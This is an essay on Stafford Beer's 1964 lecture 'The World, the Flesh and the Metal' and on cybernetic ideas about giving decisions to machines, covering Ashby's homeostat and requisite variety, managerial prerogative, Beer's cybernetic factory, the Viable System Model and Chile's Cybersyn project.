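# Stafford Beer's "The World, the Flesh and the Metal" and the prerogatives of machine systems

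## The 1964 lecture and the cybernetics behind it

"The World, the Flesh and the Metal" is a lecture by Stafford Beer (1926–2002), the British management scientist who founded management cybernetics, the application of a general theory of control to firms and governments. According to Grogan (1994), in *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994*, Beer delivered it as the Stephenson Lecture to the Stephenson Engineering Society, University of Newcastle upon Tyne, on 26 November 1964. *Nature* printed it in no. 4968, 16 January 1965, pages 223–231. Beer was then designing ways for machinery to take over decisions in industry, and by 1969 he was writing about the "prerogatives" of systems. A prerogative here is a standing claim to make a certain kind of decision.

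This account was written without access to the text of the lecture. Searches found no secondary description of its argument, but they did not cover the book-length studies of Beer. The account therefore relies on the bibliographical record, on Beer's views as his other writings and historians report them, and on the work of the cyberneticians he drew on. These sources can show what Beer held around 1964, but not what he told the engineers in Newcastle.

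### Beer in 1964

Beer came to cybernetics through operational research, which began as wartime work in which scientists used measurement and statistics to study military operations and advise commanders on how to run them better. After the war, its practitioners took the method into industry. A team from several disciplines would model, for example, the flow of steel through a works, and test changes on the model before trying them on the plant. Beer's early models of this kind used tiddlywinks, and a later one used ball bearings.

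*IFORS' Operational Research hall of fame Stafford Beer*, a career summary for the International Federation of Operational Research Societies, lists Beer's posts. From 1949 to 1956 he was production controller and head of the operational research group at Samuel Fox, a steelmaker within the United Steel Companies. From 1956 to 1961 he headed operational research and cybernetics for all of United Steel, with a staff that grew to about seventy and one of the first computers in Britain to serve management. He left in 1961 to run SIGMA (Science in General Management), a consultancy he founded with Roger Eddison. He was still its managing director when he spoke in Newcastle, aged 38.

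The titles in Grogan's list give some idea of the speaker the society had invited. Beer gave three papers at the first international congress on cybernetics, at Namur in Belgium, in 1956, and published his first book, *Cybernetics and Management*, in 1959. In March 1960 he gave two BBC radio talks called "Thinking about Machines that Think", the second of them on brain, mind and spirit. In September 1964 he addressed market researchers in San Remo on "The Sentient Ecosystem", and a year after the lecture he published an article called "Cybernetics and the Knowledge of God". The Newcastle title fits with these, since it takes the old Christian trio of the world, the flesh and the devil and replaces the devil with metal. But a title is too little evidence to reconstruct an argument from.

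### Systems that nobody can fully know

The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Beer's friend W. Ross Ashby, research director at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester, began his textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, with that definition. For Ashby (1956), a machine is a way of behaving, and its material is irrelevant. The cybernetician asks what a thing does, and especially what it could have done. Earlier biologists asked where a rabbit's egg finds the energy to grow. The cybernetician assumes that it will grow somehow and asks why it becomes a rabbit rather than another form it might have taken, such as a dog or a fish.

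This indifference to material matters for Beer's subject. If only behaviour counts, a manager, an office of clerks and an electrical circuit can all fill the same role in a control system, and an engineer can compare them by what each can do in it.

Ashby also thought that cybernetics offered a way to study systems that had defeated the usual method of varying one factor at a time, because changing one factor immediately changed many others. His examples were the cerebral cortex, the ant-hill and the human economy. Beer called such systems "exceedingly complex". Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, reports that Beer included the brain, the firm and the economy among them in his 1959 book, and held that they are unknowable in principle. A firm can still surprise its manager, however much data he gathers about it. Pickering, a historian of science, considers this the central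 point, and in a 2022 interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, he adopted Beer's definition of cybernetics as the science of exceedingly complex systems.

From the 1950s on, Beer complained that companies were buying computers only to do what their paper records already did. More records give a manager more information about the past, but Beer thought the pace of change since the war had made the past a poor guide. In 1972 he compared most enterprises to a car going flat out down the motorway with its driver watching the rear-view mirror. He wanted information systems that led directly to action and adjusted the firm to events as they happened.

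"Unknowable in principle" may be a stronger claim than Beer needed. Ashby's account of the "black box" gives a precise, more modest version. An experimenter sets the inputs of a sealed box and records its outputs. If the box behaves regularly, the experimenter can work out the rule of its behaviour from this record, but not its wiring, because indefinitely many circuits would produce the same behaviour. The experimenter also cannot return some boxes to an earlier state. Ashby mentions a new type of enemy mine that blows up during the examination, and an animal that has learned something and cannot return to its untrained condition. A firm is surely more like the animal than like a radio set, because its managers cannot reorganise it, put everything back and run the trial again. These limits are enough to support Beer's practical advice, whether or not such a system is unknowable in principle.

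### The homeostat

Beer drew on Ashby's homeostat to explain how anyone could control a system without knowing how it works. Ashby completed the device at Barnwood House in March 1948, using four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. It imitated homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and other vital quantities steady while its surroundings change. Pickering describes how it worked.

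Each unit has a movable needle that carries a current and dips into a trough of water. This current is the unit's "essential variable", the quantity that has to stay within limits. Wires join the unit to the others, which make up its environment and disturb it with their fluctuations. When a disturbance pushes the current past a preset limit, a relay moves a switch on by one step. The switch gives the unit's inner circuit a new electrical resistance, from a sequence that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The unit goes on changing its own settings in this way until it reaches one that keeps the current within its limits.

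Ashby called such a machine "ultrastable". An ordinary thermostat corrects the temperature through fixed wiring, and it can't correct the wiring itself if that is wrong for the room. The homeostat changes its structure, and comes to rest only when it has found a behaviour that keeps the critical variable within bounds (*Homeostat*, Principia Cybernetica Web). Grey Walter, another British cybernetician, was less impressed. He called it *Machina sopora*, roughly "the sleeping machine", because all its activity served only to bring it back to rest.

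Ashby chose the variable and the limits, and the machine found the setting. Nobody, including Ashby, had to know beforehand which setting would succeed or why. According to Pickering, the homeostat lay behind all of Beer's attempts to design adaptive organisations, including the "cybernetic factory" of about 1960, which was to have one as its brain.

The homeostat's method of blind search is hard to transfer from the laboratory bench to a firm. A homeostat can fail any number of times without harm. Each of the first units had 25 possible settings, so four together had 25⁴, or 390,625, and searching even a small part of that range blindly is tolerable only when a bad trial does no more than move a needle. A steelworks that tried its policies in random order might well go bankrupt before it found a good one. Beer's designs therefore needed some protection against bad trials, which the homeostat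 does not provide.

### The Law of Requisite Variety

A system's variety is the number of distinct states it can take. Each early homeostat unit had 25 settings, and so a variety of 25. Ashby's main result, the Law of Requisite Variety, relates the variety of a controller to the variety of what it has to control.

Ashby derived it from a game on a rectangular table. One player, D for disturbance, picks a row. The other, R for regulator, sees D's row and then picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome. R's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible, ideally one.

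Ashby imposed one condition, that no column contains the same outcome twice. If R makes the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so with *c* responses, R can produce that outcome for at most *c* disturbances. If there are *r* disturbances, they must lead to at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, however well R plays.

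Suppose steel strip reaches a rolling stand anywhere from 0 to 24 units too thick, in whole units, which makes 25 possible disturbances. The controller has five settings, which take off 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 units. If the strip is 13 units too thick, the best choice is to take off 10, which leaves 3. With the best choice every time, the finished strip is always 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units too thick. That is five possible outcomes, the fewest that five settings can achieve, since 25/5 = 5. A controller stuck on one setting would produce 25 different outcomes. To deliver a single thickness every time, the controller would need 25 settings.

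Ashby usually measured variety by logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

In the steel example, using base-two logarithms, the disturbances have a variety of about 4.64 bits and the responses about 2.32. The difference is 2.32 bits, which again corresponds to five outcomes. Ashby's slogan for this result was "variety can destroy variety".

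People often quote the law in a stronger form, that a controller must have at least as much variety as its environment. Pickering gives it in roughly those words. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that this is wrong as a general statement because it leaves out buffering, in which some disturbances die away before they make any difference. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Ashby had allowed for buffering. If every outcome appears *k* times in each column, the minimum falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). Suppose the next stage of the steelworks evens out the strip, so that 0 to 4 units too thick all have the same outcome, as do 5 to 9, and so on. Then *k* is 5, the minimum is 25/(5 × 5) = 1, and five settings are enough for perfect control.

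The law is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table, and Ashby insisted that it does not depend on experiment. No new circuit or material could overturn it, and it applies equally to a board of directors and a relay. Its application is uncertain because someone has to decide which disturbances to count and which outcomes to treat as different. In a firm, unlike a rolling stand, reasonable people will draw up that table differently, and the soundness of any argument from requisite variety about a real organisation depends on the table used.

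### Capacity and the right to decide

Ashby's law sets a limit on control that authority cannot alter, though people usually think of delegation in terms of who may decide and who must answer for the result. Suppose a manager has the sole right to set the rolling stand but has time for only five distinct responses. His authority covers all 25 disturbances, but his control still leaves five kinds of strip, and more authority would not reduce that number.

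Ashby himself applied the law to politics. He wrote that Hitler, who was commonly said to have total control over Germany, had only one man's power of regulation, though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. An exercise in his book makes a similar point with figures. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day against ten million, or less than 6 per cent of what he would need for complete regulation. Even with full intelligence he could not make full use of it, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Most of the responses therefore have to come from other people, whatever his rank entitles him to decide.

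The extra variety need not come from a machine. The general can rely on his officers, and a manager can hire more staff, hold larger stocks as a buffer or accept a less uniform product. Under the law, a person who is short of variety must make it up somehow or accept the consequences. Automatic control is one option, and a strong one where disturbances arrive faster than any affordable number of people could answer them. Beer's case for machinery depends on the empirical claim that modern industry faces such disturbances.

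Delegation of this kind may also give the person at the top more control than before. Ashby separated the regulator R, which answers disturbances, from a controller C, who sets the target. If R is perfect, C can get any outcome within R's range, whatever the disturbances. A manager who leaves the many small decisions about setting the rolls to a regulator with 25 settings can for the first time choose the thickness of the strip.

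Ashby assumes in his diagram, however, that R must obey C. This is obvious for a rolling stand, but much less so for a regulator built like the homeostat, which changes its own structure until it reaches a setting that nobody chose. The theorem would also hold with a machine in C's place and the manager in R's, so the choice of who sets the target needs some other justification.

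## What it means for a system to have a prerogative

One possible justification is that somebody, or something, has a right to set the target. Beer called this kind of right a "prerogative". Opening an address titled *The prerogatives of systems*, Beer (1969) defined the word as "an entitlement to priority" and immediately raised the objection that only living beings have entitlements, and that the word's most familiar use refers to human ones. The abstract in *Management Decision* ends there, without giving Beer's answer. Grogan lists an earlier printing, from January 1969, as "Prerogatives of System in Management Control".

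The priority that comes with a prerogative can be weak or strong. Torrance (2023), in *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*, a briefing for members of the British Parliament, traces the word "prerogative" to the *centuria praerogativa*, the group that voted first on a proposed law in one of Rome's assemblies. Voting first did not let that group pass the law alone. For a much stronger kind of priority, suppose a steelworks fits its rolling mill with a cut-out that stops the rolls when a hand comes too close, and forbids the operator to override it. The cut-out's signal then takes priority over the operator's wishes, but it is less clear that the cut-out is *entitled* to anything. The natural reading is that the firm owes its workers a safe mill, and the cut-out is how it meets that duty.

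Some systems are more complex than a cut-out, though, and the law already gives rights to some non-living things, such as companies. Philosophers disagree about what qualifies a company or other group to hold a right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* covers the two main theories. On the choice theory, a right-holder must be able to control whether others perform the duties they owe it. On the interest theory, it must have interests that those duties serve. A company arguably meets both conditions, while a cut-out meets neither.

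The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of a right-holder than the ability to act on beliefs and desires. A robot might have that ability and still hold no rights, because a right-holder must also be able to take on obligations, honour them and claim what others owe it in return. Their test, much like Ashby's definition of a machine, concerns what a thing can do rather than what it is made of. It seems, then, that a machine able to keep its contracts could qualify, though no control system of the 1960s came close. Beer counted firms and economies as systems along with machinery, so his question may have no single answer.

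### Right, control and answerability

When people ask who makes a decision, they may want to know who has the right to decide, whose choice determines the outcome, or who has to answer for it. The British royal prerogative shows that these can be different people. The monarch holds the prerogative of mercy, for example, but must follow a minister's formal advice on it, so the minister determines the outcome and answers for it to Parliament. Torrance quotes the legal historian F. W. Maitland's warning to students that the Crown is "a convenient cover for ignorance", because by using the word they can avoid asking who legally has the power. People who say "the system decided" can avoid the question in the same way.

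Economists have a model of how the right to decide can part company with control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right "formal authority" and effective control "real authority". In their model a boss and a subordinate each look into a set of possible projects. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows picks her own favourite. A boss who doesn't know approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because some of the projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

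*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of it she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8. The boss makes the choice in 20 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 72 per cent ((1 − 0.2) × 0.9). In the other 8 per cent neither knows enough and nothing happens. The boss can expect 0.776*B*. If she refused every project she had not investigated herself, she could expect only 0.2*B*. Approving proposals she does not understand is therefore the sensible policy, even though it gives most of the control to someone else. She keeps the full right to decide and could overrule the subordinate at any time.

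Overwork and urgency make this more likely because they leave the boss less time to find out. Ashby's general was in the same position, with far too little capacity to handle the variety he faced. Aghion and Tirole add that the subordinate has preferences of his own, and *α* measures how much these preferences harm the boss's interests.

A well-known page about answerability, which its finder dated to a 1979 internal IBM training course, states that a computer can never be held accountable and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The page's origin is uncertain. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), the image seems to have first appeared online in 2017, IBM's archivists could not find the original, and the finder lost his copy in a flood.

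The argument that a computer cannot answer for a decision, and therefore must not make one, assumes that only someone who can answer for a decision may have the right to make it. The royal prerogative is a counterexample, because the monarch holds the right and a minister answers for how it is used. The rule also does not settle who controls decisions in practice, since a manager can comply by signing whatever the computer proposes.

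### Beer's argument about researchers and managers

In October 1965, nine months after *Nature* printed the Newcastle lecture, Beer wrote about right and control in connection with human researchers. Churchman and Schainblatt's *The Researcher and The Manager* (1965) had reviewed opinions on "implementation", their term for how managers come to use the results of scientific work. *Management Science* then published comments from several readers, including Beer.

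Beer (1965), in *Commentary*, starts from the premise that the manager "holds power as of right". The "managerial prerogative" is to take decisions, make policy and exercise control. Beer also assumes that the only legitimate reason to research these activities is to improve how people carry them out, so the researcher's role is to serve the manager as a "handmaiden". A researcher who wants to criticise or even overthrow the manager must do so as a commentator, usurper or anarchist, and accept the responsibility of that role.

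Beer then denies that serving the manager means only advising him. He imagines an adviser who reports that course A seems to offer a 75 per cent chance of a $1m profit and course B a 90 per cent chance of bankruptcy. The adviser adds that he is only an adviser and that the manager must take the decision. Beer calls this decision "nugatory", meaning that it leaves the manager nothing to decide.

Some rough figures support his point. Suppose the firm is worth $5m, bankruptcy would destroy all of it, and the firm is no worse off than before if course A fails. Course A is then worth $750,000 on average. Course B carries a 90 per cent chance of bankruptcy, so to match course A it would have to gain the firm $52.5m in the other 10 per cent of cases (0.1 × 52.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.75).

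Beer's argument depends on his next claim, that researchers make decisions when they choose a model, select evidence and settle on a technique. Without that claim, the example does not show that the adviser has decided anything. If both percentages are plain facts, they leave the manager no choice, and the adviser has only reported them. But suppose the 90 per cent chance of bankruptcy comes from ten similar ventures, nine of which went bankrupt, eight of them in a slump. A second researcher leaves out the slump as untypical. One failure and one success remain, and the chance of bankruptcy drops to 50 per cent. Course B now matches course A if success would bring $6.5m, which a manager might think quite possible. He now has a real decision to make, but only because of a researcher's choice about slump years that he may never have heard of.

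Beer adds that a manager who accepts a proposal is accepting the researcher more than the proposal. He concludes that it is immoral for the researcher to drop out when it is time to put the proposal into practice.

Beer also rejects the opposite course, in which a researcher who thinks he could do the job better than the manager seizes power. He calls this "the trap of scientism". His reasons come from working inside firms. A problem always has a wider context than the one in which it is first posed, and that context affects the result. Managers also want things that the textbooks leave out. They may tell a visiting academic that they maximise profit, but they care more about policies that will withstand surprises, and their public goals are bound up with private ones. They have an intuitive grasp of what to do, which Beer counts as a strength unless they cling to it against real evidence.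 They lack training in seeing the structure of a situation and any formal means of measuring it, which the researcher can supply.

Churchman and Schainblatt had distinguished four positions on how the two should work together. Beer's verdicts follow from his argument.

| Position | What the researcher does | What the manager does | Beer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Designs a solution and hands it over | Accepts or rejects it | Absurd as method, and unethical |
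| Communication | Explains the science | Learns to understand it | Condescending if pursued alone |
| Persuasion | Works to overcome the manager's resistance | Comes round | Assumes that the manager is wrong |
| Mutual understanding | Learns the manager's problems | Learns the researcher's | The only one that works in a viable enterprise |

Beer objects to separate functions partly because of method. He argues that a researcher who stays completely separate from the firm learns nothing about it, while one who observes it changes it, and he cites the physicist Werner Heisenberg. The comparison is loose, since Heisenberg was writing about particles, but managers surely behave differently with a researcher in the room.

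### The manager's right and the researcher's power

Beer assumes the manager's right "for our purposes" without defending it. Others at the time were contesting it. Vollmer (1965), in a *Commentary* in the same issue, reports from his own studies that as firms became more bureaucratic, a new concern for employees' rights developed to balance "managerial prerogatives". Employment became less like a relation between master and servant and more like a limited contract between equals.

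Beer's assumption may still serve as a rule of professional conduct, much as a barrister can represent a client without vouching for him. But it does not help a researcher judge where the manager's right ends, for instance when a plan would harm the workforce. Beer would let the researcher object as a private person. That is a lot to ask of someone on the firm's payroll, and Beer thought that British operational researchers depended on their employers to an "alarming" degree, so much that some had compromised their objectivity.

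The two halves of his argument are also in tension. If the decisions belong to the manager by right, and researchers can't avoid taking some of them, then researchers exercise a power to which they have no right of their own. The two claims are consistent, because the right to decide is different from control over the outcome, and Aghion and Tirole's boss keeps the right while losing much of the control. But the result is awkward for an ethic that rests on the manager's right. One possible answer is that the manager has delegated this power. Evan (1965), in a *Commentary* of his own, observes that a manager who acknowledges a researcher's expertise is in effect delegating some of his power. However, the manager in the example never knew about the slump years, and it is hard to see how he could have delegated a choice he did not know existed.

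Researchers might instead try to give the power back by reporting probabilities and leaving every judgement of what matters to the manager. Philosophers of science were already debating a version of this idea. Richard Rudner held that scientists make value judgements as scientists, because no hypothesis is completely verified and someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, cites Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

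Jeffrey's scientist is close to the adviser Beer attacks, and the slump years show the weakness of this position, because the probability itself depended on a choice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also agrees with Rudner's conclusion, arguing that science advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons. A careful adviser could at least report both figures, 90 and 50 per cent, and explain the difference. That would return one decision to the manager, but not all of them, because a model contains far more choices than anyone has time to review.

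Beer's remedy is mutual understanding, which has some merit. A manager who works alongside the researcher can hear about the slump years and object, and a researcher who stays for the implementation can answer for the result. But staying also gives the researcher more influence. Abrams (1965), in a *Commentary* on the same paper, doubted that anyone had shown scientists to be fit for a position from which their value judgements would dominate. He also worried that bringing the two sides closer might lead to "the sterility of harmony", when conflict would have been more fertile. Warren Bennis, who studied organisations, suggests in his *Commentary* (Bennis, 1965) that expert power may be enough where human values are not much involved, and that the need for mutual understanding grows as they become more involved. If he is right, managers can leave the thickness of steel strip largely to the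 expert, but not the decision to close a mill.

None of these writers was discussing machines, so applying Beer's argument to machines is an inference. The part about control applies easily. A machine that recommends a course of action works from a model, a body of evidence and a technique, and whoever chose these has already made some of the decisions, even if a manager approves every recommendation. The ethical part applies differently, because a control circuit has no duty to serve and can't behave immorally. The duties would have to fall on the people who design and install it.

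A machine like the homeostat finds its own settings, so the manager may keep the right to decide even though neither he nor the designer chose the setting that determines the outcome. By Beer's reasoning, the designer could not then hand over the machine and leave the manager solely responsible for it.

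## Which decisions Beer's designs gave to machines and which to people

Beer had already designed a factory around a machine of this kind. In June 1960, at a symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois's Allerton Park, he described a "cybernetic factory" with an artificial brain that would adjust itself to the market. Pickering's longer history, *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), traces this design from the 1960 paper to the model of organisation that Beer published in 1972. The Newcastle lecture came between the 1960 design and the 1972 model, which divide decisions between people and machines quite differently.

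### The cybernetic factory of 1960

Engineers at the time were looking forward to the "automatic factory", in which machines would control other machines and route materials from one operation to the next without human help. Beer thought this was not automatic enough. He compared it to a "spinal dog", a dog whose nervous system a surgeon has disconnected from the higher levels of its brain. Such a dog keeps its reflexes but cannot learn. An automatic factory could correct a drift in the thickness of its steel, but it could not adapt if customers stopped buying steel. Discussing a similar case in his interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering says nobody can calculate what the factory should do next. The few remaining managers would have to act as the missing brain, but Beer thought they were poorly connected to the factory because news reached them only at intervals.

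Beer's remedy was a chain of three machines, labelled T, U and V. The T-machine does the work of the senses. It takes in figures on the firm's surroundings, such as orders and supplies, and on its internal state, such as stocks and performance, and groups them into meaningful patterns. The U-machine is the brain. It was to be some form of Ashby's homeostat and would search for a way of running the factory that suited both the factory and the market. The V-machine turns a decision expressed in the T-machine's patterns into detailed instructions, for example to order stock or start a production run.

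Beer called this process mutual vetoing. If an engineer wires two homeostats together, each changes its setting when its current goes out of bounds. That change alters the current it sends to the other and may push that one out of bounds in turn. Each in effect vetoes the other's settings until they reach a pair that both can hold. In the cybernetic factory, the U-machine would be one homeostat and the firm's environment the other. This comparison somewhat overstates the firm's power, because customers can veto its policy by going to a competitor, while few firms can do much to veto what the market does.

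In Beer's design, machines would decide what the factory bought and made, while people would still decide whether there should be such a factory. Managers would manage the machinery that ran the company instead of running the company themselves. Beer made an unfortunate comparison to eugenics, by which he meant that managers would speed up or slow down the growth of businesses and decide which "species" to create or let die.

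Someone would still have to set the machine's target. Beer wanted a brain that would run the company "under the evolutionary criterion of survival", but a homeostat needs a measurable quantity to hold within limits, and according to *The Cybernetic Brain* he had not yet defined one. A U-machine might hold profit steady by laying off half the workforce, or hold employment steady by running the firm into debt. Whoever chose the quantity, presumably the managers one level up, would determine thousands of later decisions without seeing any of them.

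### Templeborough

By 1960 Beer's group had simulated a cybernetic factory at Templeborough Rolling Mills, a division of United Steel that made steel rods. Each day the mill produced nineteen kinds of figures, from tons bought to tons requested. Clerks processed them by rules the operational researchers had set, reducing them to twelve variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic environment. Staff plotted the results on boards in an operations room. The managers stood in for the U-machine by reading the boards and deciding what to do.

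The twelve variables all depended on ratios of expected to actual behaviour. Beer held that no model of an exceedingly complex system could be adequate, so he corrected each prediction by a running measure of how accurate earlier ones had been. If the model predicts that an order will take 10 hours to roll, and recent orders have taken 20 per cent longer than predicted, the corrected forecast is 12 hours. Nobody has to find out whether a worn roll, a slow crane or an arithmetic mistake caused the difference. The method works well while the errors stay consistent, but badly when something new goes wrong.

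None of the three machines existed. Beer was confident that he could automate the clerks' work, and with it the T- and V-machines, but the simulation could not show that a machine could do the managers' part, because the managers were doing it. It did show how much somebody has to decide before a manager sees any figures. Beer acknowledged that sorting the data into nineteen categories had taken "a large number of decisions". The artificial brain was eventually to make these decisions itself, but in the meantime his researchers made them. They were in the position he described in 1965, when he argued that a researcher who selects the evidence has already made part of the manager's decision.

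### Water fleas and ponds

Beer ended his 1960 talk by saying that the first U-machine might be made of hardware, "or colloid, or protein", and he meant this literally. Ashby's law implied that the brain of a factory would need great variety, and a computer with enough of it would have been extremely expensive. It would also have needed a blueprint, and Beer wanted to avoid having to "design the damn thing". He said engineers think of their materials as inert lumps to fashion and assemble. A living system already has enormous variety and copes with surprises, so he hoped to find one and harness it.

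In 1962 Beer reported on his experiments with pond organisms. He put iron filings among the dead leaves in a tank of *Daphnia*, or water fleas, which swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnetic field. Electromagnets could then carry information to the colony, and changes in its electrical properties would be the output. But the water slowly filled with tiny magnets, and whatever organisation the colony had begun to develop collapsed. Next he tried *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that react to light, with a lamp as input and a photocell as output, but they tended to lie still. He then stocked a large tank with pond life from Derbyshire and Surrey, including a leech, and tinkered with it at night. The work was unfunded and done in his spare time, and it ended soon afterwards.

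Pickering attributes the failure to the practical difficulty of connecting a factory to a living system of sufficient variety, and sees no objection in principle. But there may be one, because a pond adapts in ways that keep the pond going, and those need not help to make steel. Beer's wiring could in theory have solved this problem, since a lamp that shone whenever the mill's figures were bad would keep disturbing the pond until they improved. But the mill would have had to run under every arrangement the pond tried on the way, as it would with a homeostat.

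Beer's collaborator Gordon Pask expected biological computers to have a management style unlike any human manager's, and thought that people would have to find out what it was and whether they could live with it. That would have been a real transfer of control, because a firm can ask a manager why he cut production but could not get an explanation from a pond. Beer did not consider this a drawback. He told the Allerton Park audience that with such a machine "you do not want the answer", only the use of it.

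### The Viable System Model

When Beer spoke in Newcastle in November 1964, his cybernetic factory had no brain, and his attempts to grow one had lapsed. His 1966 book *Decision and Control* briefly mapped the human nervous system onto the structure of a firm, as Thomas (2006) notes in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* Beer developed this into his next design, which he set out in full in *Brain of the Firm* in 1972 and which became known as the Viable System Model. "Viable" means capable of independent existence, and Beer held that any organisation able to survive a changing environment needs five linked systems of control.

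| System | Counterpart in the body | Job | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limbs and organs | Does the firm's work, for example in four subsidiaries | Each unit's own managers, within an overall plan |
| 2 | Sympathetic nervous system | Damps conflicts between units, such as hoarding of scarce material | The units' controllers, with guidance from System 3 |
| 3 | Base of the brain (pons and medulla) | Looks after the units as a group and reallocates resources | Managers and operational researchers, using models; a statistical filter selects what goes higher |
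| 4 | Diencephalon and ganglia | Watches the outside world and plans changes | Senior managers in an operations room, using computer simulations |
| 5 | Cortex | Sets policy | The directors |

In System 4, people filled the roles that Beer had once meant for ponds. *The Cybernetic Brain* describes it as the old chain of T-, U- and V-machines with the humans left in. Beer still wanted computers to gather and process as much of the information as possible, but he had given up on doing without managers, apparently because he could not build a U-machine. In 1954 he had looked forward to "a fully mechanized form of control", and in 1962 he was still convinced that the biological work would pay off. Neither view suggests that he believed only people ought to run a factory.

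Operating units in the model have considerable independence. Beer thought a subsidiary should manage itself most of the time, much as a heart speeds up and slows down without any conscious decision. Each unit is itself a viable system, with five systems inside it. Higher management supplies the plan and steps in when performance departs from it. Beer wrote in 1979 that management should intervene only as far as the cohesion of the whole requires, but this limit is flexible because higher management judges what cohesion requires.

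Beer meant the levels to negotiate by the same mutual vetoing he had planned for the U-machine. For example, System 4 might propose a new plan for the firm. System 3 would run it through its models, find that it overloaded a subsidiary and send back an amended version, and the exchange would continue until both could accept the plan. The models would also correct themselves in light of events. They could change the strength of the link between demand and revenue, for example, but not the form of the equations, which stayed as the modellers had written it.

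Machines kept the important power to select what people would see. This is less than the power to run the factory, but a director can't decide about a problem that the machines filter out. The filter at System 3 discards almost all the information that reaches it. If one of a unit's performance ratios leaves its agreed range, an "algedonic" signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) automatically goes up to System 3, which may pass it higher.

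Beer saw that automation could destroy the informal links between a firm's foremen. He had collected scores of cases in which the foremen of neighbouring departments kept each other informed over tea or by telephone. These links appeared on no organisation chart, so nobody thought to automate them, and they disappeared when computers replaced the foremen. He wrote that computers do not develop "the trick of shouting to each other across the void". He did not object to automating a department, but whoever did it had to find out first what the foremen had been deciding between themselves.

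### Chile and the charge of technocracy

Beer had one chance to build the model from scratch. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the Chilean state development corporation, asked him to help manage the industries that Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that Beer's team used telex machines to link factories across the country to a single mainframe computer in Santiago. The team also began an economic simulator and built a prototype operations room, which Beer described as "a control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship".

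Beer found that about a dozen daily figures were enough to monitor a plant, including absenteeism as a measure of morale. The software used statistical forecasting to distinguish the start of a trend from a temporary blip. It warned the plant's managers first, and if they didn't fix the problem within an agreed time, it alerted the level above. The program therefore determined what counted as trouble and when superiors heard of it, while people decided what to do. Beer meant System 5, at the top, to represent the president, but when he drew this last box while explaining the diagram to Allende in November 1971, Allende said "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

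Others saw the system as a means of ruling people. In February 1973 Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that Beer had produced "a tool that vastly increases the power at the top". Thomas collects several later attacks. John Adams, reviewing one of Beer's lectures that year, described the model as "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny", and in 1977 Patrick Rivett asked who controlled the controller. Medina reports that the Chilean opposition called the system a new form of government surveillance.

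Beer replied that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". He wanted workers to control the use of the system and to design the models of their own factories, since nobody knew a plant better than those who spent their lives in it. He also had the operations room fitted with controls that needed no typing. The critics had overlooked the vetoes, which count against the charge of tyranny. On paper, at least, a lower level could refuse a plan and send back another.

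Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that a viable system can keep itself steady but has to get its purposes from somewhere else, and that in Chile they came from the government. Beer had tried to deal with this by proposing a dial that television viewers could turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" during a political speech, with the total shown on screen to both the public and the politician. His son Simon built ten of the dials, but the fifteen friends who tested them soon learned to rig the result, and Chile never adopted them. Ulrich also objected to the automatic warnings. A manager who uses judgement in passing on bad news can learn which troubles will resolve themselves, and can shield his workers from a vindictive superior. A program that reports every lasting deviation gives workers no such protection. It also stops a manager from hiding a failure, which is presumably what Beer liked about it,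 but that is an advantage only if the people at the top want to help.

Thomas defends Beer by arguing that the critics had too narrow an idea of freedom. Allende's coalition estimated that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished, and a system that raised production could widen their families' choices even if it gave them no say in running it. This is a fair answer to Ulrich's complaint that Cybersyn merely made workers better tools of production. Thomas adds that the model is value-free and can't be blamed for how people use it. Thomas concedes a good deal here, because a model that suits any use does nothing to prevent a bad one. Swann (2018), in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics*, is more hopeful and looks to Beer's work for a way to organise radical movements.

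Pickering is sympathetic to Beer and thinks the critics misread the design, but he concedes their main point. In *The Cybernetic Brain* he accepts that experts devised the model, that nobody asked Chilean workers what arrangement they would like, and that a government could easily switch off the vetoes and leave a one-way chain of command. Something close to this happened under Allende himself. During the truck owners' strike of October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and send fuel and goods where they were needed most. This worked, and Beer was delighted, but the levels did not bargain over plans. In July 1973 the political opposition sent Beer messages that praised Cybersyn as Allende's best project and proposed to continue it without the "nonsense" about worker participation.

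## How Beer's position compares with other arguments about delegating control

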